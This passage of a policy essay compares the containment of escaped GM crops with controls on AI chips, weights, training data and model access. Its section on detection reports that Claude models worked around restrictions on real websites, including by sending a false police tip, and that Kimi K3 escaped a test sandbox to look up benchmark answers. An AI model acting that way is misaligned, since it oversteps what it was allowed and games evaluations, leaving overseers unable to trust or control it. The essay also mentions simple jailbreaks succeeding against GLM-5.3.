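LibertyLink rice 601 was an experimental rice that could survive a weedkiller. Its developer, Bayer CropScience, stopped work on it in 2001 and never applied to sell it. In August 2006 the US government announced that traces had appeared in the previous year's commercial rice crop. Bayer called the leak "an act of God", and investigators could not establish how it happened.

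The FDA saw no safety problem, because crops already on the market contained the same new protein. A few months later USDA approved the rice retroactively, but it remained illegal abroad. The European Union demanded tests on American long-grain rice, other buyers switched suppliers, and prices fell. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay $750 million to about 11,000 American farmers, an average of roughly $68,000 each.

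The clean-up was fairly successful. Authorities and seed companies tested seed and withdrew the affected variety. Price and Cotter recorded the rice in 28 countries in 2006, then a rapid fall in cases over the next three years and a last case in 2011. An insect-resistant rice that escaped in China was much more persistent and still appeared in European imports in 2013. Farmers there had grown it illegally, so there was no single supplier whose seed could be corrected.

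### Creeping bentgrass: an escape that continues

Creeping bentgrass is a turf grass used on golf courses. The Scotts Company wanted a version that would survive the weedkiller glyphosate, so that greenkeepers could kill weeds without killing the grass. The plant is hard to confine because it lives for years, spreads by creeping stems as well as by seed, and has wild relatives in Oregon, where Scotts ran large trials.

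In 2003 wind carried pollen and seed out of the trial area. Researchers later found modified plants growing wild up to 3.8 kilometres from the site, and the grass has since crossed with another species already established in the region. Scotts paid a $500,000 penalty in 2007. Nobody has reported danger to people from contact with the grass. It has mostly caused problems for farmers and water managers, because it clogs irrigation canals and they need something other than glyphosate to kill it.

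Years of spraying and digging have not removed the grass. USDA stopped regulating it in 2017, although Scotts had agreed not to sell it. On many sites the plant evidently replaces itself faster than people remove it, so its reproduction number is above 1. A fine or settlement can compensate people for a shipment of rice, but it can't remove grass that has already spread.

Of the three escapes, the rice was the least worrying biologically, but it led to by far the largest payment. The farmers really lost their markets, and most of that loss came from the rules and preferences of foreign buyers. The size of a settlement is therefore a poor guide to the hazard, because a leak can be very expensive without being dangerous.

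### Counting the leaks

No government keeps a worldwide record of such escapes. The register that Price and Cotter analysed belongs to GeneWatch UK and Greenpeace, which have campaigned against modified crops. Becky Price was a consultant to GeneWatch and Janet Cotter worked for Greenpeace, so they had an interest in finding many incidents. Their method was fairly careful, though. They required a DNA test, a government report or reputable press coverage as evidence of each incident, and counted repeated discoveries of one crop in one country as a single incident per year.

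Price and Cotter found 396 contamination incidents in 63 countries between 1997 and 2013. Rice accounted for a third of them, though no country was growing modified rice commercially. Nine cases involved crops that no government had approved for sale, so a crop can get into food even when it is kept off the market.

The total is a poor measure of harm, because it combines mislabelled food, illegal planting and plants growing wild. It also depends heavily on who was looking for leaks. About 60 percent of the incidents came from the European Union's food alert system, and Germany was among the countries with the most, although it grew hardly any modified crops. Elsewhere many leaks must have gone unnoticed. Regulators generally did not require companies to supply a test for an experimental crop before planting it, so an outside laboratory might not know what to look for.

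A survey by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has the same problem. Eco-Business' *FAO* reports 198 incidents from 2002 to 2012, 138 of them after the start of 2009, but 37 of the 75 countries surveyed had little or no ability to detect modified crops. Better testing may explain part of the increase. In UN News' *Steady increase in incidents of genetically modified crops found in traded food*, Renata Clarke, who ran the survey, said the numbers were small compared with the millions of tonnes traded every day.

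More recent European figures are lower. VLOG's *Focus on Contamination Risks* (2026), from a German association for food without genetic engineering, lists ten alerts in 2025, compared with an average of about 34 a year in the same alert system from 1997 to 2013. The drop could mean fewer leaks or fewer tests. One of the ten alerts concerned green papaya from Thailand, where officials ordered farmers in 2004 to destroy modified papaya trees.

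In a separate article, Cotter and Price conclude that the only way to prevent contamination is to keep modified organisms in laboratories or specialised greenhouses. They are probably right if the goal is no contamination at all. The canola, maize and rice cases support premise 1 of the argument from leaks, at least for outdoor crops. But Cotter and Price also say some clean-ups succeeded, and their register does not show that every escape did enough harm to justify ending outdoor cultivation.

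### How much stray material the law accepts

The EU requires labels on food that contains approved modified crops, but makes an exception for small amounts that producers could not reasonably avoid. The limit is 0.9 percent of each ingredient. If soya flour makes up a tenth of a biscuit and 2 percent of that soya is modified, the maker must label the biscuit because the soya is over the limit, even though modified soya is only 0.2 percent of the whole biscuit. A producer who adds modified soya on purpose must label it at any level.

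Crops that the EU has not approved face stricter limits:

| Material | EU limit |
|---|---|
| Approved crop in unlabelled food or feed | 0.9% of each ingredient, if unavoidable |
| Certain crops without current EU approval, in animal feed | 0.1% |
| Unapproved crop in food | Zero |
| Crop from a field trial | Zero |

FarmingUK's *UN reports increased incidences of GM cross-contamination* explains that the 0.1 percent limit replaced a policy of zero tolerance for feed. The limit covers only crops that another country has approved and that are awaiting an EU decision or have an expired approval. Regulators chose 0.1 percent because it is about the lowest level that different laboratories can measure consistently. The limit is therefore close to zero tolerance with an allowance for measurement error. Such an allowance would have solved some of the problems that better instruments created for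 the Delaney Clause.

Other countries set different limits. The American labelling rule allows up to 5 percent of an ingredient to be genetically modified if this is unintended. Some governments treat any detectable trace of an unapproved crop as illegal, while others decide case by case. A cargo that is legal where it was loaded can therefore be illegal where it arrives. Countries also approve crops at different times, so zero tolerance can block trade even when the importing country's scientists expect to approve the crop later.

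### Edited plants that tests may not recognise

Thresholds work only if a laboratory can tell modified material from ordinary material. Newer methods can change a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from an unrelated species. The result may be identical to a natural mutation, in which case no DNA test could show how the change came about.

In May 2020 USDA exempted plants with certain changes that conventional breeding could also produce. Farm and environmental groups sued. On December 2, 2024, the *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California ended a revision of the rules that USDA had announced 20 years earlier. Judge James Donato found that the agency had acted "arbitrarily and capriciously", according to Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024). In American law, this usually means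 that an agency did not give adequate reasons. But Donato did not accept every complaint, and he let the agency choose how to use its powers over harmful weeds, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture*.

USDA went back to its older rules within weeks, ending the exemptions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA reverts to pre-2020 regulatory framework for genetically engineered organisms*. As in the PCB case, the court objected to the agency's reasons for an exemption without ruling out all exemptions.

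The EU, by contrast, has loosened its rules for some edited plants. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, subject to limits on the size and number of changes. Once officials have confirmed that a plant qualifies, the rules for genetically modified organisms no longer apply to it. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide can't enter category 1. Category 2 covers the other edited plants, which still need a risk assessment, approval and a label. The European Commission says the new rules will apply from July 17, 2028.

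Seed from category 1 plants must carry the label "NGT-1", but food made from them does not have to. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accuses the European Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Supporters of the rules can reply that officials can't enforce a limit on material they can't identify. This is a good argument against a numerical threshold for these plants but a weaker one against food labels, because producers could rely on records instead of tests, as they do for free-range eggs.

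### Three harms that need different limits

People object to stray transgenes for at least three reasons, and a limit that suits one can be useless for another.

The first risk is to health, and it depends on which protein the plant makes and how much of it people eat. A trace of a harmless protein needs little control, but a powerful drug could be serious even as a trace in breakfast cereal. Because outdoor confinement is imperfect, the safest course is to check a new protein before the first field trial, and since 2006 the FDA has invited companies to submit such early assessments. The 2004 National Research Council study behind *Biological and Operational Considerations for Bioconfinement* suggested keeping hazardous products out of common food plants. A company could, for example, make a drug in tobacco in a greenhouse instead of maize in a field.

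Percentage limits hardly matter for ecological spread, because a shipment can meet the 0.9 percent limit and still start a wild population. Regulators need to know whether the crop has wild relatives nearby and whether the gene would help them. In one experiment, wild sunflowers with an insect-killing transgene suffered less damage and produced more seed, which could make a troublesome weed worse. Most escapes are probably less serious. Price and Cotter cite a 2012 study by the plant geneticist Norman Ellstrand, who found that transgenes rarely moved into wild plants and more often reached other varieties of the same crop. That supports strict control of a few combinations of gene, species and place. For example, bentgrass in Oregon has several wild relatives to cross with, while modified maize in Iowa has none.

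The third harm is the loss of the choice to grow or buy unmodified crops. Someone may want that choice for religious or environmental reasons, or out of distrust of seed companies, even if the modified crop is safe. A percentage limit makes sense for this harm, because most buyers who want unmodified soya would probably accept a bag that is 99.5 percent unmodified and would not pay several times as much for purity. But the limit has to be low enough for the label to be useful to these buyers, and somebody has to pay for meeting it.

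### Who pays for a leak

Organic farmers argue that a tolerance makes them pay for other people's crops. Organic standards forbid modified seed, so a farmer near modified maize may have to leave a strip of land unplanted, sow late, buy tested seed and test the harvest. In the mid-2000s a purity test cost about $500 per batch of seed. If a buyer allows 0.9 percent modified material and the seed already contains 0.4 percent, pollen and mixing can add only another 0.5 percentage points before the farmer loses the sale, and the neighbour whose pollen uses up that margin pays nothing.

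Campaigners make the same complaint in *GM Contamination in Canada*, which describes farmers as the first to pay when modified plants escape. In American survey data covering 2011 to 2014, 92 organic farms reported losing a total of $6.1 million, or about $66,000 each, because of modified material in their crops. The total excludes the cost of buffer strips and tests, and the income lost by farmers who stopped growing maize because the risk was too high.

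The usual reply is that organic farmers choose a demanding standard and charge higher prices for meeting it. Growers of sweetcorn or certified seed also pay to keep their crops apart from their neighbours'. The reported losses were tiny compared with American organic sales of tens of billions of dollars a year. And organic farmers would often be worse off without a tolerance, because they could lose their certification over a single stray plant.

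A small tolerance for modified plants would have protected Steve Marsh, an organic farmer in Western Australia, better than zero tolerance did. In 2010 modified canola blew onto his land from the farm of his neighbour, Michael Baxter, and Marsh found about 245 plants. He grew grain and kept sheep, and had no canola for the plants to fertilise, but his certifier applied a zero-tolerance policy and withdrew organic approval from about 70 percent of his farm. Marsh sued Baxter for A$85,000 and lost. The trial judge thought that the certifier had misapplied its own standard and that Baxter had harvested his crop in an ordinary way.

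A tolerance sets only how much contamination is acceptable, not who should pay to stay below it. The higher price of organic food doesn't settle that question either. Organic farmers can reasonably bear the cost of a standard stricter than the law requires, but it is harder to see why they should pay for all of a risk that appeared when their neighbours changed crops.

The new EU law leaves much of this cost with farmers who avoid the technology. Organic farmers may not use edited plants of either category, but unavoidable traces of category 1 plants will not count as a breach. This protects their certification, though a buyer can still reject the crop. The Commission must later assess the burden on organic businesses, according to the European Parliament's summary. VLOG's *EU deregulation* advises farms that certified organic seed is the most effective way to reduce the risk, so the farmer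 avoiding the technology must again take the precaution.

Governments can divide the cost in different ways. Denmark set up a compensation fund in 2004 and charged growers of modified crops a fee per hectare to pay for it. German law can make a grower liable for a neighbour's losses without proof of carelessness, and where several growers might be responsible, any of them can be liable for the whole amount. Such liability gives farmers a strong reason to prevent leaks, but it can also discourage them from planting a harmless crop. A fund is less harsh on growers and suits approved crops that many farmers plant, since it may be impossible to trace the pollen to one field. Lawsuits work better when a leak has a single identifiable source, as in the rice farmers' case against Bayer.

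## What present controls on AI hold back and what gets through

Seed companies could test their stocks for Bayer's stray rice and withdraw the affected variety. An AI model is harder to withdraw once it has spread, because every download is a perfect copy and nobody has a complete list of who holds one. But making a model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money, so AI is much easier to control before the model exists.

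Developers guard a model's *weights* most closely. The weights, also called parameters, are a file of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. A *closed* model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers send requests over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, so its developer can't withdraw it. The most capable models at a given time, known as *frontier models*, are currently closed.

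Governments and companies can intervene at five points:

| Point of control | Typical measure | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences | Smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad |
| Training | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Skills the model picks up from harmless material |
| Stored weights | Computer security at the developer | Stolen files, and rivals who train on the model's answers |
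| User access | Identity checks, refusals, monitoring | Users who get round the checks |
| Release | Delaying or withholding publication | Everything, once somebody publishes |

### Chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, though it has changed the limits several times. By Suleyman's criteria, chips should be the easiest part of AI to contain, because they are physical and expensive and very few companies can make them.

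China has far less AI computing power than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Their colleagues Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. They put its capacity at roughly 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

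Export controls explain only part of this gap. American companies also spend much more on data centres, and Europe has far fewer of Nvidia's best chips than the United States, even though it can buy them. But the controls seem to hold back China's own chip industry. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's output will be about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's in total computing power, and the controls restrict the most important ways Huawei could expand.

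Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand arrived illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

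Chinese companies may get more computing power legally, by renting chips in foreign data centres, than through smuggling. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian site ServerNews, cites the South China Morning Post and puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Even if customs officers stopped every smuggled chip, this capacity would remain, much as perfect tracking of opioid pills would have missed legal overprescribing.

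Both routes may now be narrowing. The technology commentary *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes American moves in November against smuggled chips, rented chips and the copying of American models' answers. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. The shortage also gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, which could weaken the controls later.

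Leaked chips do damage roughly in proportion to their number. Leaked weights are more like a germ, since one copy can supply everyone.

### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first try to make the model less dangerous. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes as the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. The model's hacking ability rose during this training, although Moonshot had not set out to produce a hacking model. The ability came partly from security material in the general training data and partly from security exercises among the model's practice tasks.

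Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It also trained a version without the cuts, so the comparison is unusually clear. In the test, which akmaier describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a model tries to build working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each.

The unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The additional training therefore raised the score by about 57 percentage points, and filtering removed 9.5 of them, or one-sixth. Filtering also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but an attacker who needs only one working attack can try another target.

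The benefit to the public was probably smaller still. Moonshot reported that a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Someone who wanted the most capable free hacking tool could have downloaded that model, so one company's restraint may change very little unless its competitors also hold back. Moonshot's stated aim, though, was only to avoid making open-weight models more dangerous than closed ones already on the market, and it argued that defenders need capable open-weight models too.

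Filtering training data may work better for subjects that overlap less with useful skills. Finding a flaw in a program is close to ordinary programming, so a model that learns one learns much of the other. Knowledge of dangerous germs is easier to separate from what else a model learns. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed such material from the training data of fairly small models and found that the models still lacked that knowledge after a good deal of further training, with little loss of general ability. But the models could use dangerous information that a user supplied.

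### Stolen weights and copied answers

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta published the weights of later versions itself, so the leak probably mattered little, but it showed how quickly a controlled release can become an open one. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and judged that stopping the most capable states from doing so would require much more investment in security.

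A rival can also learn from a model without stealing it. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on another's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable and of having access to restricted Nvidia chips. If the distillation accusation is true, Moonshot gained capability from Fable through ordinary customer access while the model's weights stayed secure.

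Distillation may pass on only some of a model's abilities. Kimi K3 was much further behind American models at building attacks on software than its general ability would suggest, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. A closed model that refuses to help with hacking gives a rival few answers to learn it from. But Moonshot had closed much of that gap by the autumn, so any such protection lasted months at most.

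### Deciding who may use a closed model

Closed models allow the strictest control over users, because each request passes through the developer's servers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

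Five months later, the same authors reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, had strong capabilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while none of them worked against the protected Claude models. The authors work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so they have an interest in the comparison. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports similar weaknesses in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit group, in which the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks.

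The US government also began to intervene directly in who could use the best models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could access the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

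The directive covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer worldwide. American hospitals and banks therefore lost access too. Anthropic had no equivalent of the import certificate that identifies the buyer of a morphine shipment.

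Anthropic restored the models on July 1, after 19 days. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government had still not published the framework in October, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Nobody outside knows what the system requires, so it is hard to say whether it has failed.

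The episode shows that a government can withdraw a closed frontier model within hours or days. It is much less clear that the withdrawal made anyone safer. Some attackers may have lost a tool for 19 days, but defenders lost the same tool, and both could still use older models.

### Export law after publication

The government has no comparable power over weights that are already public. Export law requires exporters to get permission, but a download in Brazil from a server in Singapore may involve no American exporter. American rules have also traditionally exempted software that anyone can obtain without restriction. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which don't need the US government's permission to publish.

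Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech, which further complicates any attempt to license their publication by Americans (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). If weights are speech, a licensing system would have to meet the US Constitution's strict conditions for government approval of what people publish.

Khawam still thinks export controls can work at the right points. Chips are the obvious one, because a model needs them after its release as well as before. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 2,800 gigabytes, the combined memory of 35 H100 chips. A teenager can download the file but can't run it on a laptop. But a criminal group with money can rent the hardware, and smaller versions or future chips will lower the cost.

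Two weeks into the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute irrelevant. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies had just urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren interpreted this as a sign that they believed it was no longer possible to keep the AI abilities used in such attacks from malicious users.

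He was right about the direction but somewhat early. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives scores on a general index that can be used to date the overlap. Claude Fable 5 appeared around June 9. By November 4 at the latest, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher. Control over Fable 5 could therefore restrict access to its general level of ability for just under five months. Organisations could prepare a lot in that time, but only if they started at once.

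### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat it. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights. It then grew by a day each day, because the closed models' record of past scores doesn't change and no better open-weight model had come out. If a new open-weight leader arrives every 90 days and is always 64 days behind on arrival, the lag climbs from 64 days to 154 before falling back, and averages 109. A headline on release day will therefore make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they usually are.

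Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average at four months since January 2026 on its own general index. In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months before. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

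The choice of test makes a large difference to the measured lag. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, and this may improve its score more than its ability. A model that is three months behind on a public index could therefore be further behind in practice.

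These figures also leave out closed models that companies have not released. If a developer keeps a new system to itself for three months, an open-weight model that is three months behind the public frontier is six months behind the developer. Anyone with access to the private system gets some extra time to prepare, but nobody else can prepare for abilities they don't know about.

A lag also doesn't measure how dangerous the trailing model is. A lag of a year would be too short if last year's closed models could already cause a disaster, though even a day would be acceptable if closed models could do little harm. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests of both models on three simulated networks, which found that the gap had broadly held while open-weight models had become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June, even after Moonshot's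 filtering. Neither model completed the hardest network.

A model months behind the frontier can still be useful to attackers. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Chip controls may add billions to the cost of developing a frontier model, but they barely affect the cost of using one that someone else has developed and released for free.

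The controls have held back China's supply of chips much more effectively than the capability of its models. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power but still produces models only a few months behind the leading ones, partly because its developers can concentrate their chips on a few projects, rent more abroad, and learn from published research and American models' answers.

### Two months to notice a false police tip

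Quick detection limited the damage from violations of the rules on ozone-depleting gases. AI developers should find detection easier, since they run closed models on their own computers and can examine what the models did. In October 2026, however, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and the company's own work. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

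In July, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both October 2026).

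Anthropic described the overall effect as minimal, and a junk message to the police is a small harm. The delay in noticing it is more worrying, because something more harmful might have gone unnoticed for just as long. It took that long even though Anthropic, unlike the inspectors in Syria, needed nobody's permission to look.

Anthropic corrected the problem more quickly and quite drastically, by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could do this because it controlled the computers. If a downloaded copy of an open-weight model did the same thing, the developer might never hear of it and would have no way to stop the next incident. The Next Web reports that Kimi K3 had already escaped from a sealed test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

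Slow detection also uses up the time that controls buy. Suppose a closed model has a dangerous ability that open-weight models will gain in three months. If its developer takes two months to discover that people are misusing the ability, defenders have only one month to respond before everyone can download it. (The researcher Helen Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*.)

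### Delay is easier to measure than harm prevented

The evidence for delay is fairly strong, since several groups using different tests find that open-weight models trail closed ones by months. Developers clearly contribute to this delay by keeping their best models closed, because those models could otherwise be downloaded at once. There is also good evidence that chip controls raise costs in China. Only a handful of companies can currently train a frontier model, but training is so expensive that this would probably be true without any regulation.

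There is much less evidence about harm. The best candidate for a benefit is the 10,000 vulnerabilities that defenders found with Mythos Preview, but finding a vulnerability protects users only after someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Attackers might also have taken years to find some of the flaws. Estimating how many attacks were prevented would require estimates of how widely the fixes were installed and how soon attackers would have found the flaws.

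In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that some people called "Black October". He sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. A rise in disclosures could mean that defenders are using AI to find old flaws faster, or that attackers are finding them too. It is impossible to tell from the disclosures alone which explanation is right, or what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been open to everybody in April.

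An open-weight model becomes available almost everywhere on the same day, so researchers can't compare places with and without it, as they did with American cold-medicine laws. They could still compare attacks just before and after a major release, or look for a drop in attacks during the 19 days when Anthropic's two models were offline. But they would need reliable records of when attacks began and which models the attackers used, and victims often know neither.

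## Restricting access, building resilience or prohibiting development

Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so governments have to decide how to use that time. Some experts want tighter controls, so that terrorists never get the most dangerous AI. Others expect dangerous AI to spread whatever governments do, and would put most of the effort into protecting power grids, hospitals and public health. A third group wants to ban superintelligence everywhere, because they think it would kill everyone before people could adapt to it.

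People with these aims disagree about what counts as failure:

| Aim | Main fear | What counts as failure | Leaks its supporters can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | Terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen or shut down a power grid | Terrorists get AI that can help them kill on a huge scale | Some smuggled chips, and theft by a rival superpower |
| Build resilience | Attacks, and too much power in a few hands | An attack does severe damage because there was only one line of defence | Almost any leak of a model |
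| Prohibit development | AI that nobody can control | Anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence | Small training runs |

None of these approaches calls for perfect containment of AI in general. Supporters of prohibition come closest, but they demand it only for superintelligence, and most would let people keep using today's models.

### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their case for restriction, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), has three premises:

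1. AI will let small groups make pathogens or attack infrastructure on a scale that used to take a government or a team of experts.
2. In both fields, attackers have a lasting advantage over defenders.
3. AI depends on chips, weights and access to models, and governments and companies can guard all of these.

They conclude that states should keep the most dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states.

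Premise 2 limits how much they want to restrict. They would let a technology spread freely if it helped defenders more than attackers, and they see a clear case for limiting it only if it favoured attackers and could cause a catastrophe. A virus can spread while scientists look for a cure. Power and water companies may run software with known flaws for years because they can't stop their machines to update it or because its maker has gone out of business.

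Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where they should be. The chips could also report their own location. A signal can travel at most about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a message from a server in Singapore reaches a chip and the reply returns within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China. A chip in the wrong country could shut itself down. These features are meant to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver, and are "not intended to achieve perfect security".

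Hendrycks and colleagues think companies should protect model weights from terrorists and disloyal staff, but that keeping them from China would take years and do more harm than good. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and expelling them would drive that talent abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about publication than espionage, because publication would also give the weights to terrorists, who are far more likely than governments to make bioweapons. They therefore want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

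For models that customers use online, they recommend several layers of protection. Developers would train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check who the customer is, so that real virologists could still get help. Like barriers to pollen, the layers protect much better together than separately, unless one trick gets past them all. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filters or customer checks.

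### A capability that gets cheaper every year

Premise 3 becomes less true over time. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025). She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier, that some people will attempt them and that society isn't ready, but she doesn't accept that keeping such AI from spreading is the only answer.

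Toner distinguishes two things a government might want to control. A government that wants to know who could build superintelligence has a *frontier target*, meaning the most capable models at the time. The best model costs more to train each year, so few organisations can afford to train one, and officials can watch them. A government that wants to stop novices from making smallpox has a *fixed-capability target*. Once somebody has built a model with a given ability, the cost of building another with that ability falls quickly.

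*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips at first, at this rate it would take about 1,100 after two years, 120 after four and 14 after six. A government can find every cluster of 10,000 chips, but to find every cluster of 14 it would have to inspect small companies and university departments.

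Toner imagines the same thing happening to nuclear weapons. If bombs needed less and less uranium, governments could begin by guarding large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since soil naturally contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

She argues that governments should use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads, to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power companies rework their security, use the best models for defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Many of these measures don't involve AI.

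A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by predicting it earlier. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable software, and open-weight models are four months behind closed ones. If the hospitals start when the first closed model gains the dangerous ability, they will finish 14 months after open-weight models have it. If evaluators predict the ability a year in advance and the hospitals start then, they will be only two months late. While lags are this short, early warning may add more time than any feasible restriction.

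Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for biological threats had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known ones. She also warned that a buffer might be too short. If several new dangers arrived within a few years, she wrote, "I don't particularly like our chances."

Toner's argument covers people misusing AI and explicitly excludes the risk that AI systems themselves will escape human control. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than people. She suspects that some supporters of nonproliferation are really worried about such machines, and talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. If so, they are defending permanent restrictions when they actually want a delay of a year or two, which she would support.

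### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more hostile to restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and they recommend *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main protection against catastrophe. They developed the argument in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It rests on three premises:

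1. An attacker needs more than a model. Making a biological weapon, for instance, also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.
2. Defenders can block attackers at those later stages, and the same defences work against people who don't use AI.
3. Limits on access will sooner or later fail, and enforcing them gives governments more and more control over what people may build and publish.

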